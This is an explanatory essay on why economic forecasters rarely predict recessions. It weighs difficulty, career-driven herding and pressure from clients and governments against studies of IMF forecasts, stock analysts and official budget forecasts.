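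Credit growth also predicts forecast errors. *Macrofinancial Causes of Optimism in Growth Forecasts* (Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf, 2021) studied the growth forecasts that accompany IMF loans. It measured how far private credit, as a share of GDP, had risen relative to its trend in the two years before each loan, using only figures available at the time. After a typical large rise of 8.1 percentage points, growth forecasts for the next two years were too optimistic by an extra 0.6 percentage points a year. The pattern was at least as strong after 2010, when the risks of credit booms were already well known.

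The IMF and the borrowing government agree on these forecasts, so politics could have affected them. But Carrière-Swallow and Marzluf found the same pattern in 2,056 private consensus forecasts for 67 countries, though it was a bit less than half as strong. They think forecasters too often mistake a temporary credit boom for lasting financial development, since the two are hard to tell apart at the time. That would be an error of judgement rather than a lack of information or courage.

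Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The IMF assigns mission chiefs, who lead its work on individual countries, in a partly random way. Beaudry and Willems used this to compare the chiefs and found that some are more optimistic than others. Missing information can't explain the difference if the chiefs have access to similar data. Overly optimistic forecasts may also contribute to some bad years. Beaudry and Willems found that too much optimism about a country tends to cause an economic contraction a few years later, apparently because governments and businesses borrow too much.

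These findings show that forecasters did not make the best use of what they knew, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that a good forecaster would rarely have predicted a recession. For the private consensus, an 8.1-point rise in the credit measure implies lowering the growth forecast by about a quarter of a point a year, for example from 3% to 2.75%. A better reading of the yield curve would have helped more with probabilities, but most growth forecasts would have turned negative only if it had pushed the chance of a recession above one half.

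This view explains most of the early misses in growth forecasts. It doesn't explain why forecasters' stated recession probabilities varied so little a year ahead, even though the yield curve contained useful information, or why some forecasters are persistently more optimistic than others. It also doesn't justify publishing "2% growth" without adding the chance of a recession.

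## Second view: forecasters protect their careers by staying near the consensus

Take a bank economist whose rivals all forecast growth for next year. The economist can join them or forecast a recession alone, with these effects on their career (in invented units):

| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the crowd | 0 | −1 |
| Alone | +3 | −10 |

Employers rarely promote a forecaster for agreeing with the consensus, but they forgive a miss that every rival shared. An economist who is alone in predicting a bad year gains some fame if right, but could lose their job if wrong.

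If the chance of a recession is p, forecasting one alone is worth 3p − 10(1 − p) on average, and forecasting growth with the crowd is worth −p. The lone forecast is better only if 14p is greater than 10, so p must exceed 10/14, or about 71%. An economist who puts the chance at 60% expects to lose 2.2 by forecasting a recession and 0.6 by forecasting growth, so they will forecast growth even though they think a recession is more likely.

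An honest forecaster who publishes the most likely outcome would start forecasting a recession when its probability passed 50%. With these payoffs, career risk changes the forecast only when the probability is between 50% and 71%. That range depends heavily on the payoffs. If being alone and right were worth +30, the threshold would fall to 24%, and economists would forecast recessions that they thought unlikely. To support this argument, we need a reason to expect payoffs like those in the table, and evidence that forecasters face them.

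### Why agreement can look like skill

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives a reason why employers might punish a wrong forecast less when others made the same one, though an employer who cared only about accuracy would make no such distinction. In the paper's model, managers copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. This is wasteful for society but can be rational for a manager with a reputation to protect. The model assumes that able managers tend to see the same evidence, while the others each see unrelated noise.

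Suppose forecaster A publishes first and forecaster B second. Each has a 50% chance of being able, and nobody knows who is, including the forecasters. All able forecasters see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time. The others see evidence that is no better than a coin toss, and each has a separate coin. Growth and recession are equally likely at the start. If an employer assumes that both forecasters report what they saw, the employer should put these probabilities on B being able once the outcome is known:

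| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B agreed with A | 65% | 46% |
| B disagreed with A | 53% | 13% |

In this example, two able forecasters would never disagree, so a disagreement shows that at least one isn't able, and the outcome suggests which one. If both are wrong, they may both be able but have seen the same misleading evidence. B's rating therefore falls from 50% to 46% if both are wrong, but to 13% if only B is wrong.

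Now suppose A forecasts growth and B's evidence points to a recession. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so B puts the chance of a recession at 50%. B can expect an average rating of 33% after forecasting a recession and 56% after agreeing with A, and would forecast a recession only if at least 88% sure of one. B therefore forecasts growth too, which adds no information, though a reader who sees both forecasts may think it does.

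A clever employer will realise that B would have copied A anyway and stop treating their agreement as a sign of skill. But copying still protects B, because the employer learns nothing about B and so has no reason to lower B's rating.

In a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that this kind of herding doesn't require able forecasters to see the same evidence. If their evidence were independent, B's rating would depend only on whether B was right, so B would predict whichever outcome looked more likely. In most years growth already looks more likely than recession, and A's forecast of growth strengthens that impression, so B will often follow A despite having evidence of a recession. This makes career risk harder to detect, because an honest forecaster who publishes the most likely outcome would make the same forecast.

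### Reputation and contests

In the examples so far, forecasters choose between growth and recession. In the model in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), they can publish any number. They all start with the same view of next year, called the prior, and each then receives some private evidence.

Suppose the prior is 2.5% growth with a standard deviation of two points, which implies about an 11% chance that output falls. A forecaster's own evidence points to −2% and is as reliable as the prior. The best estimate is halfway between them, at 0.25%.

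If clients take that forecast at face value, they can work out that the evidence behind it pointed to −2%. They will later judge the forecaster by comparing this with actual growth, because better forecasters tend to have evidence closer to the truth. The forecaster expects growth of about 0.25%, and so would look better if clients thought the evidence had pointed there. To make them think so, the forecaster must publish about 1.4%, which is halfway between 0.25% and 2.5%. In general, if an honest forecaster gives their own evidence a weight of w, a forecaster who wants to impress trusting clients gives it a weight of w².

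A contest in which the closest of many forecasters wins a prize has the opposite effect. Most entrants are near the prior, so a winner there shares the prize with many others. A forecaster who moves a little further from the prior is almost as likely to be right and would share the prize with fewer people. In equilibrium each forecaster gives their own evidence a weight C, where C² = r(1 − C) and r is the reliability of that evidence relative to the prior. Here r is 1, so C is about 0.62.

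| What the forecaster wants | Weight on own evidence | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest error | 50% | 0.25% |
| To impress trusting clients | 25% | 1.4% |
| To win a contest | 62% | −0.3% |

Only the contest entrant forecasts a recession.

But if clients know that forecasters shade towards the prior, they will correct for it, and the forecaster's best response will change again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no equilibrium exists in which forecasters fully reveal their evidence, so forecasts become imprecise. In one equilibrium, forecasters communicate only whether their evidence was above or below the prior, which in the example means forecasting either 3.6% or 1.4%. They would never predict a recession, no matter how bad the evidence was. Yet their forecasts would be right on average, so a standard test for bias would not detect the problem.

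The IMF's forecasts have shown little consistent bias, and it has very rarely forecast recessions early. This version of the argument fits that record, but so does the view that the IMF honestly publishes the outcome it considers most likely.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputational theory in a laboratory, where evaluators compared each report with the outcome. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, since a weak prior gives them less reason to report the expected outcome instead of what their own information suggests. But they behaved in two ways that the standard theory doesn't predict.

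### Do famous experts play it safe?

A forecaster's existing reputation may also matter. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model an expert who recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about the expert's ability, or a risky one. If the expert loses F from a visible failure and gains S plus a bonus b from a visible success, the expert recommends the risky option when its chance of success exceeds F/(F + S + b).

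With F = 10, S = 3 and no bonus, the threshold is 10/13, or 77%. This is higher than the 71% above because the safe option never embarrasses anyone in their model, whereas a recession embarrasses everyone who forecast growth. A bonus of 7 would lower the threshold to 50%. Without a bonus, doubling both F and S would leave the threshold unchanged, so an expert who cares twice as much about reputation is no more cautious.

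Lukyanov and Vlasova's main result is that the threshold rises with reputation if failures become more damaging relative to successes. For example, an unknown expert with F = 4 and S = 4 needs a 50% chance of success, while a famous one with F = 15 and S = 2 needs 88%. They suggest this happens partly because organisations act on famous experts' advice more often, which makes those experts' failures more visible. But the chance that an organisation acts on the advice cancels out of their formula, so the result depends on the assumption that failures become relatively more damaging. Lukyanov and Vlasova acknowledge that the pattern can reverse if successes become more impressive for famous experts.

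Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that career concerns push some experienced forecasters away from the consensus. Forecasters who don't know how good they are should be cautious, but those who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate. Able forecasters' honest estimates vary more, so a bold forecast looks like a sign of ability.

### What happens to analysts who stand out

The best evidence on careers comes from stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerages. They publish many forecasts under their own names, and researchers can see when they change employers.

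Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, studied how analysts' forecasts related to whether the analysts later lost their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them after bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. This is close to the payoff table's prediction, because it suggests that employers punish inexperienced analysts for departing from the consensus as well as for being wrong.

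Analysts seem to respond to this, and the more established ones seem to take more risks. In their 1998 working paper, Hong and colleagues found that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones and tended to publish earlier. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (2005), Clement and Tse likewise found that boldness increased with experience, past accuracy and brokerage size.

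The penalty for boldness may have shrunk. In a 2015 master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino repeated the test on US data from 1983 to 2013. Bold analysts were still more likely to leave, but the effect was smaller, especially after 2003, once US regulators had tightened the rules on analysts' conflicts of interest. Marcelino assumed that analysts had lost their jobs if they stopped appearing in the database, as about 345 did each year. This measure is rough because analysts can also leave the database when they take better jobs.

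Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, reduced this problem by tracking analysts' moves between brokerages. Their data covered 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages from 1983 to 2000, and they treated the ten or so most prestigious brokerages each year as the top tier. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecasts over three years exceeded the average forecast by other analysts for the same companies. In a typical year, 2.7% of experienced analysts outside the top tier moved into it, and 7.8% of those inside moved out. The table shows how these rates differed for analysts with extreme records.

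| Analyst's record | Chance of moving up | Chance of moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic 10% | 90% higher | 38% lower |
| Most pessimistic 10% | 6% lower (not significant) | 10% higher (not significant) |
| Most accurate 10% | 41% higher | 32% lower (not significant) |
| Least accurate 10% | 52% lower | 62% higher |

The figures for optimism and pessimism control for accuracy, so greater accuracy doesn't explain why the optimists moved up. They tended to be less accurate than other analysts. The 90% figure is barely statistically significant, though, and the true effect could be much smaller.

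These results don't match the payoff table very well. Brokerages did punish inaccuracy, but they rewarded analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus. They did not clearly penalize pessimists, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a penalty. Hong and Kubik think brokerages valued optimists because optimistic forecasts help sell shares. Unlike the fear of being the only one who is wrong, this incentive gives forecasters a reason to avoid bad news in particular.

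Career risk could be greater for economists who forecast recessions than for analysts. An analyst makes dozens of forecasts every few years, so an employer can overlook one bad mistake. Recessions occur in about 12% of years, so an economist may face only a few in a career, and one false alarm could dominate their record. But this is a guess about economists based on evidence about analysts. Nobody seems to have measured what happens to economists after a false alarm as carefully as Hong and Kubik measured analysts' moves between brokerages.

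### Forecasters who exaggerate their differences

Researchers can test for herding by checking whether the gap between a forecast and the consensus predicts the forecast's error, as long as they account for what everyone knew at the time. When a forecast is above the consensus, the outcome should tend to be higher still if the forecaster herds, because they have probably held back, and lower than the forecast if they exaggerate.

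Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Eric Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) that found strong exaggeration in analysts' earnings forecasts. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts gave too much weight to their own information on average, and did so more when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus. Analysts therefore seem more willing to exaggerate good news than bad.

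Economists have sometimes behaved the same way. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) studied the Blue Chip survey and found that independent forecasters strayed further from the consensus than those who worked for banks or manufacturers. Ferderer and Freedman (2016) explain in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?* that Laster and colleagues concluded the independents were giving up some accuracy for publicity. This makes sense if a small consultancy gains more from a famous success, and loses less from a mistake, than a bank's economist does.

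These findings are a serious problem for the claim that forecasters always stay near the consensus. But the evidence on economists is old and covers forecasts about a year ahead. Lahiri and Sheng couldn't replicate Laster and colleagues' result with newer data, and Ferderer and Freedman think that forecasters' incentives changed. From 1981, the most accurate forecaster in the Blue Chip group received an annual award that came with $5,000 and plenty of press attention. The prize money never increased, the press began losing interest in the 1990s, and winners began declining the money in 2009.

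Over roughly the same period, Blue Chip forecasters came to agree much more, with the variance of their growth forecasts falling by more than 70% between 1977 and 2011. Their consensus forecasts for 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate over those years, and errors at those horizons tended to be larger when forecasters agreed more. Ferderer and Freedman blame herding, including the spread of shared computer models. They quote the economist Victor Zarnowitz, who wrote that "few forecasters take the risk of signaling a recession prematurely ahead of others".

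Their evidence for herding is only suggestive. Their sample ends in 2011, so the huge errors of the financial crisis probably have a large influence on the results for the later years. Agreement alone also doesn't make a consensus worse, since forecasts of 1% and 3% have the same average as two forecasts of 2%. Forecasters will also agree more without any herding if they have better information or the economy becomes calmer.

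Exaggeration may improve the consensus. As with slow revisions, an average of honest forecasts reacts too little to what the forecasters collectively know. If many forecasters have the beliefs in the earlier example and growth turns out to be −2%, their honest forecasts average 0.25%, while their contest entries average −0.3%. A contest can therefore make individual forecasts worse but help the group predict a recession.

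### When to expect clustering or exaggeration

Forecasters can be expected to stay near the consensus when an employer or client judges them informally, when they have a job to lose and are unsure of their own ability, and when everyone shares a strong view of what is likely. They can be expected to exaggerate their differences from the consensus when the rewards go mainly to the winner, or when they have little to lose. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* gives an example of the second pattern. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through a competition for rankings or rewards were more likely to become bolder than those who were ahead, especially near the end.

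Real forecasters often face both incentives at once. To get a rough idea of which is stronger, we can compare their forecasts with those expected in a pure contest where nobody has private information. Forecasters in such a contest should spread out to match the probabilities they all believe, so if they believe there is a 30% chance that share prices will fall, about 30% of them should forecast a fall. The S&P 500 fell in about 30% of the years from 2000 to 2022, so in a pure contest about three of the 11 brokerages in Reuters' latest survey would forecast a fall in 2027, but none does. A strategist's job evidently isn't much like a pure contest, but strategists could be herding, honestly forecasting the most likely outcome or trying to please clients.

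Forecasters can also cluster around a pessimistic forecast. Suppose the economist at the start of this section faces the same payoffs, but the rivals all forecast a recession. A lone forecast of growth is now worthwhile only if the chance of growth exceeds 71%, so the chance of a recession must be below 29%. When the chance of a recession is between 29% and 71%, the economist will forecast whatever the rivals do.

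In late 2022, when most economists expected the recession that never came, the Philadelphia Fed's survey put the chance of a fall in GDP in the following quarter at 47%. A one-quarter fall isn't quite the same as a recession, but 47% is well inside this range, and the same evidence could have supported a consensus for growth. Forecasters usually start from growth because most years are good, but in 2022 a familiar argument about interest rates led them to start from recession. So career risk can explain both why forecasters rarely predict recessions and why they occasionally all predict one together, but it doesn't explain a preference for good news.

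Career risk can also make forecasters slow to revise their forecasts. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models experts who forecast from one piece of evidence, receive a second and then forecast again. An able expert's evidence is usually right both times, so changing a forecast can look like a sign of low ability. Less able experts may therefore repeat their first forecast even when the new evidence contradicts it, particularly after learning that a colleague agreed with them. An economist who forecast growth in October may be reluctant to forecast a recession in January for the same reason.

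A year ahead, this kind of delay probably matters more than career risk. US forecasters then put the chance of a fall in GDP at only about 18%, so an honest economist and one protecting their career would both forecast growth. Forecasters may have shaded those probabilities too, although the survey's anonymity gave them less reason to. When GDP fell, their average estimate for the current quarter was 56%, which is within the 50% to 71% range where career risk can keep a forecaster from predicting a recession. Career risk therefore more plausibly explains the 69 recessions the consensus still missed in April of the recession year than most of the 148 it had missed a year earlier.

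## Third view: forecasters avoid bad news that clients and governments do not want

On this view, forecasts lean towards good news because many forecasters depend on people who want to hear it. Companies pay the banks whose analysts rate their shares, finance ministers oversee the officials who forecast their budgets, and governments that borrow from the IMF negotiate with it over the policies that its forecasts for them depend on. A forecaster who worried only about their reputation would have no reason to prefer good news to bad.

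The difficulty of foreseeing bad years wouldn't make an analyst more optimistic about a client than about any other company. If the payer's wishes cause the errors, they should go mainly in one direction and be largest where the payer cares most. The best tests therefore compare forecasts of similar things by forecasters with different employers or clients.

### Business from the company being judged

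When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank, the underwriter, to arrange the sale. An analyst at the same bank then often advises investors on whether to buy the shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that in the 1990s, analysts who helped win this business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. The paper also quotes a Morgan Stanley memo, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 1992, stating a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

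Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 or 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations by the lead underwriter's analysts with those by analysts at other firms. The returns below are relative to those of companies of similar size.

| | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Return in the 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
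| Return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client most wants help. Prices rose less after their recommendations than after other analysts', so investors may have discounted the advice a little, but that difference could be due to chance. Investors clearly didn't discount it enough, because the shares went on to do much worse than the ones other analysts recommended.

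Differences in skill can't easily explain this. For 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the bank's "buy" recommendations did worse on its own clients than on other banks' clients. If the recommendations were equally good for both groups, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time.

The analysts may still have been sincere. A company is likely to choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the underwriter's analyst may start out too optimistic. Analysts may also see their own bank's deals as special. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether the bias was deliberate or an honest result of how companies choose banks. Of the 26, 23 said it was deliberate, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking. This is weak evidence because it is a few people's opinions about other people's motives.

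*Conflict or Credibility* argues instead that these conflicts of interest helped investors, because an analyst's praise could convey good inside information that a company couldn't publish without risking a lawsuit. But if underwriters' analysts had mainly passed on good inside information, their recommendations should have done better than other analysts'.

The comparison may even understate the bias. *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) points out that analysts at other banks also have a reason to rate a company favorably, because their banks may want to win its business. Only three of the 360 recommendations that Michaely and Womack found were to sell, although all three came from analysts at other banks.

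### Access to managers

Analysts also want a company's managers to talk to them. *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) argues that an optimistic forecast can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one, because optimism helps the analyst get information from managers.

Suppose an analyst with no access to managers makes an unbiased forecast of earnings per share, with a standard error of 20 cents. If the analyst adds 5 cents to every forecast, managers share more information, and the random error falls to 15 cents. The mean squared error drops from 20² = 400 to 15² + 5² = 250. An employer who rewarded analysts only for accuracy would therefore still get optimistic forecasts. Lim found that the pattern of bias across analysts and companies was consistent with this model.

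If analysts are optimistic in order to keep their access to managers, they should be less biased about figures that matter less to managers. Mest and Plummer (2003), in *Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias*, compared forecasts of earnings with forecasts of sales, which managers care about less, and found that analysts were more optimistic about earnings. This fits the payer view, but earnings are also harder to forecast than sales, which could explain some of the difference.

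Just before a company announces its results, its managers would rather have a forecast they can beat than a high one. *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2001) describes how analysts start the year too high and then lower their forecasts to a level the company can exceed. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain why forecasts go from too high to too low just as managers' wishes change.

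This flexibility is also a weakness of the theory. Ke and Yu (2006) note that some studies assume managers prefer optimistic forecasts while others assume they prefer pessimistic ones. A researcher who can choose the payer's preference after seeing the data can explain any bias, so the theory needs separate evidence of what the payer prefers.

### Dropping a company instead of criticising it

An analyst who thinks badly of a company can stop writing about it. *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997) found that analysts tended to start covering a company when their information about it was favourable and to stop when it was unfavourable. The data covered 523 analysts and 3,774 companies, according to *The Trouble with Good News* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 1997). Newly added companies had higher returns on equity than those the analysts already covered,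 and dropped companies had lower returns.

When pessimistic analysts don't publish, the average forecast can be too optimistic even if every published forecast is honest. Suppose five analysts expect a share to return 12%, 8%, 4%, 0% and −4%. Their average is 4%, but if the two most pessimistic don't publish, the published average is 8%. If the five had expected 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%, leaving out the two lowest forecasts would have raised the average only from 4% to 5%. The distortion is therefore largest when analysts disagree most, which may well be when investors most need to hear from the pessimists.

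Analysts who kept covering a company were also slower to deliver bad news. The median time between upgrades was 98 days, compared with 127 days between downgrades. McNichols speculated that analysts sometimes warned fund managers by phone before the bad news became public.

Pressure from the company is only one possible reason for this. McNichols also pointed out that a brokerage can sell a good report to any investor, while a bad one interests mainly those who already own the shares. In that case, customer demand would favor good news even if nobody asked an analyst to hide anything.

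### Different messages for different audiences

*Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) compared analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts for the same companies to find out whether analysts believed their own advice. An analyst who was sincerely too optimistic would be too optimistic in both, while one who wanted to please managers would publish a high recommendation and an earnings forecast that the company could easily beat.

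A study of US companies that had recently sold shares, using data from 1994 to 2002, compared analysts whose bank had underwritten a sale with other analysts. On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), the underwriters' analysts gave an average rating of 4.02, while the others gave 3.87. But the underwriters' analysts forecast earnings that were 7 cents a share lower.

The same pattern appeared in individual analysts' work. The further an underwriter's analyst rated a company above the consensus, the further below the consensus their earnings forecast for it tended to be. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found no such relationship for other analysts. This is much better evidence of deliberate bias than the survey of 26 professionals, because sincere enthusiasm for a client would have raised both the rating and the forecast.

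Some of the mismatch came from delay. Underwriters' analysts waited 68 days longer than others to downgrade a company, although they revised their earnings forecasts about as quickly. Their recommendations eventually came to match their forecasts. But a failure to notice the bad news wouldn't explain the delay, because the analysts had already included that news in their forecasts.

Small investors tended to take analysts' recommendations literally, while large investors discounted them and paid more attention to whether analysts had raised or lowered their earnings forecasts. An inflated recommendation could therefore please managers and persuade small investors to buy without misleading the large investors whose opinion mattered to the analyst.

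Some analysts may privately tell large investors something different from what they publish. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, identified cases where an analyst publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to that analyst were selling it. Those managers were more likely to vote for the analyst in contests for star analysts, apparently in return for the private information. The evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded the conversations. But among the shares these analysts recommended, those the voting managers bought did better than those they sold.

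An analyst's career can also depend on what the payer wants. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who combined high recommendations with low earnings forecasts were less accurate, but that the combination helped them stay at their firm or avoid demotion. These analysts could protect their careers by pleasing a client, without having to stay near the consensus.

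### Governments' own budgets

An optimistic budget forecast lets a government cut taxes or raise spending without appearing to plan a large deficit. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) found that official forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average about both growth and the budget balance, and more so during booms.

Official forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, according to *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts*, NBER's summary of the paper. So a government that forecasts a deficit of 1% of GDP three years ahead should expect one of about 2.5%. The US bias three years ahead was around 3% of GDP, according to a passage by Frankel that the Mercatus Center quotes.

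Some of this bias could be innocent, because a finance ministry that publishes the most likely outcome will be too optimistic on average. Private forecasters have the same problem, so they are a useful comparison. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* examined 31 countries and found that official forecasts had a larger optimistic bias than private ones for budgets two years ahead and for GDP one and two years ahead. The difficulty of foreseeing recessions can't explain this gap unless governments are worse at forecasting, and they should know more than anyone about their own budgets.

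### IMF forecasts for countries that borrow from it

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble, usually on condition that they follow an agreed programme of policies. It also forecasts how their economies will do under the programme. *Optimism Bias in Growth Forecasts* (Ismail, Perrelli and Yang, 2020) acknowledges that an optimistic forecast may make it easier to approve a programme that requires large policy changes. If the payer view is right, the IMF should therefore be more optimistic about countries with programmes than about others.

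On average it wasn't. Ismail and colleagues found that between 2003 and 2016 the IMF's growth forecasts were slightly less optimistic for programme countries than for the rest. (They counted countries with low-interest IMF loans, which are mostly poor, among the rest.)

Ismail and colleagues cite a study by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office of 103 programmes approved between 2002 and 2011. It found that growth forecasts were much too optimistic for countries that borrowed more than the IMF's normal limits, but only slightly too optimistic for those within the limits. The IMF tended to correct the optimism at the first review, usually three to six months after the programme began. This is roughly what we would expect if the IMF were most optimistic when it most needed a loan to go through. But the largest loans also go to countries in the worst trouble, whose economies are probably the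 hardest to forecast.

Planned policy changes account for part of the optimism. Programmes often require governments to reduce their deficits, which tends to slow growth in the short run. Ismail and colleagues counted a planned reduction as large if it was well above what the country had usually managed. In their main estimate, each 1% of GDP in a large planned reduction was associated with a growth forecast about 0.11 percentage points too high outside programmes and 0.26 points too high within them. However, this difference is only weakly significant and disappears in the data for 2009 to 2016.

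An honest mistake could produce the same numbers. Suppose the IMF assumes that reducing the deficit by 1% of GDP lowers growth by half a point, when it actually lowers growth by about three-quarters of a point. For a country that plans a reduction of 3% of GDP, the growth forecast will be about 0.8 points too high, even if nobody has pressured the forecasters. Ismail and colleagues think that such underestimates may explain some of the optimism.

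The IMF may also assume that governments will do what they promise. Gaudin, Harnoys-Vannier and Kessler, in *How Do Debt Forecasts Get Wrong?*, collected 605 debt assessments that the IMF and World Bank made for low-income countries between 2013 and 2024. After five years, debt was on average 10% of GDP higher than forecast, mainly because governments ran larger deficits than expected. For countries in programmes, the debt forecasts were better but the deficit forecasts were worse. Gaudin and colleagues conclude that the IMF tends to overestimate what is politically feasible. The IMF could hardly forecast in a programme document that the government will break its promises, since that would be an argument against the loan. Such a forecast is therefore better read as describing what will happen if the programme works.

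### Could predicting a crisis cause one?

Some official forecasters have a more respectable reason to avoid bad news, because their warning could cause the crisis it describes. Suppose a government owes as much as its annual GDP and must soon refinance all of that debt. At 4% interest it would pay 4% of GDP a year, which it can afford, but at 10% it would default. If the IMF predicts a default, lenders may demand 10%, and the government will then default even though it could have kept paying at 4%.

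Some evidence suggests that optimism helps the economy in the short run. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) cites several studies in which mistakenly good news about the US economy raised later activity. In the paper's own data, a more optimistic IMF forecast was followed by about two years of faster growth.

But growth was slower from the fourth year onwards. Beaudry and Willems compared IMF mission chiefs, judging each chief's optimism by their forecasts for other countries. They estimate that overestimating growth by one percentage point a year raises the chance of a recession three years later by about eight percentage points, from a base rate of 25%. (They count any year in which GDP per person falls as a recession, so recessions are more common than in An and colleagues' data.) Fiscal crises and new IMF programmes also became more likely.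 The extra borrowing that followed optimistic forecasts seems to have paid mainly for consumption, since investment fell as a share of GDP.

The eight-point figure is uncertain. It comes from a model that adds a second measure of optimism. The simplest version of that model failed a standard check of its assumptions, although a version with more economic variables passed. Beaudry and Willems also found no clear effect in advanced economies, perhaps because people there have many other forecasts to use. Even so, the results suggest that official optimism can cause harm as well as prevent it. A cautious forecast may also help a country avoid a bad year. Beaudry and Willems cite Chile, which based its budgets on a conservative copper price in the late 2000s and so had money to spend when the global financial crisis hit.

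These results are about optimism over several years, so they don't show what would happen if the IMF predicted a default during a bank run. Silence could be justified then, but it is much harder to justify a year or more ahead, when a government still has time to act on a warning. Silence also loses its value once lenders know that the IMF would never predict a crisis, because its growth forecasts will no longer reassure them.

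Fear of causing a crisis doesn't explain much of the failure to predict recessions either. Beaudry and Willems suggest that the IMF may be reluctant to "rock the boat", but private forecasters, none of whom can start a financial crisis alone, missed recessions about as often as the IMF.

### Where the lean should be strongest

This view explains share recommendations and official budgets better than it explains growth forecasts for the year ahead. If the IMF generally inflated its growth forecasts to please someone, they should have been too high in ordinary years too, and they weren't.

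The pressure to avoid bad news probably depends on who uses a forecast and what they want from it. A bank's growth forecast goes to many clients, and some of them, such as investors in government bonds, may profit from a recession. No single client would gain much from a forecast of 3% instead of 2%. By contrast, a company that has just sold shares cares a lot about its rating, and a government that wants to cut taxes cares about its budget forecast. The bias is also larger in longer-range forecasts, where it is hard to show that a forecast is unreasonable.

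If this view is right, the bias towards optimism should be strongest when an organisation forecasts its own failures, as a bank does when it estimates its trading losses, because the forecaster works for the organisation that the bad news would hurt. The bias should also shrink if the payer loses influence over the forecaster, as regulators intended when they restricted how banks could pay their analysts.

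## Which view survives when the incentives change

The three views imply different results if forecasters keep the same information but face different rewards. If bad years are hard to foresee, the forecasts shouldn't change. If forecasters stay near the consensus to protect their careers, their forecasts should spread out in both directions when they are anonymous. If forecasters avoid bad news to please whoever pays them, their forecasts should become more pessimistic once the payer loses influence over them.

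Regulators, companies and researchers have changed forecasters' incentives in several ways, which lets us check these predictions. Most of the changes weren't experiments, though, and other things often changed at the same time.

### Removing forecasters' names

At the end of each year, *Business Week* used to print economists' forecasts for the next year beside their names. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used these forecasts to test whether concern for reputation affects what economists predict. Older and more established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts, although economists who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to move further from the consensus as they aged. An early version of the study covered 118 economists and 15 computer models from 1971 to 1992, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The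 Numbers Game* (1996). Each additional ten years of experience moved a forecaster's growth forecast another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus.

Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, looked for the same pattern in the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey and didn't find it. Komaki and Yajima (2009), in *マクロ経済予測の予測形成におけるPublicity効果*, report that the estimated effect of experience was negative but not statistically significant.

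The effect of experience also disappears in other surveys that print forecasters' names. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the Wall Street Journal's panel of economists from 1982 to 2002. Economists with ten years on the panel were about 0.04 points closer to the average interest-rate forecast than newcomers were. Komaki and Yajima compared two named surveys with two anonymous ones, mostly between 1999 and 2008, and found no significant effect of experience in any of them. Stark's result is therefore weak evidence that anonymity stops forecasters from showing off.

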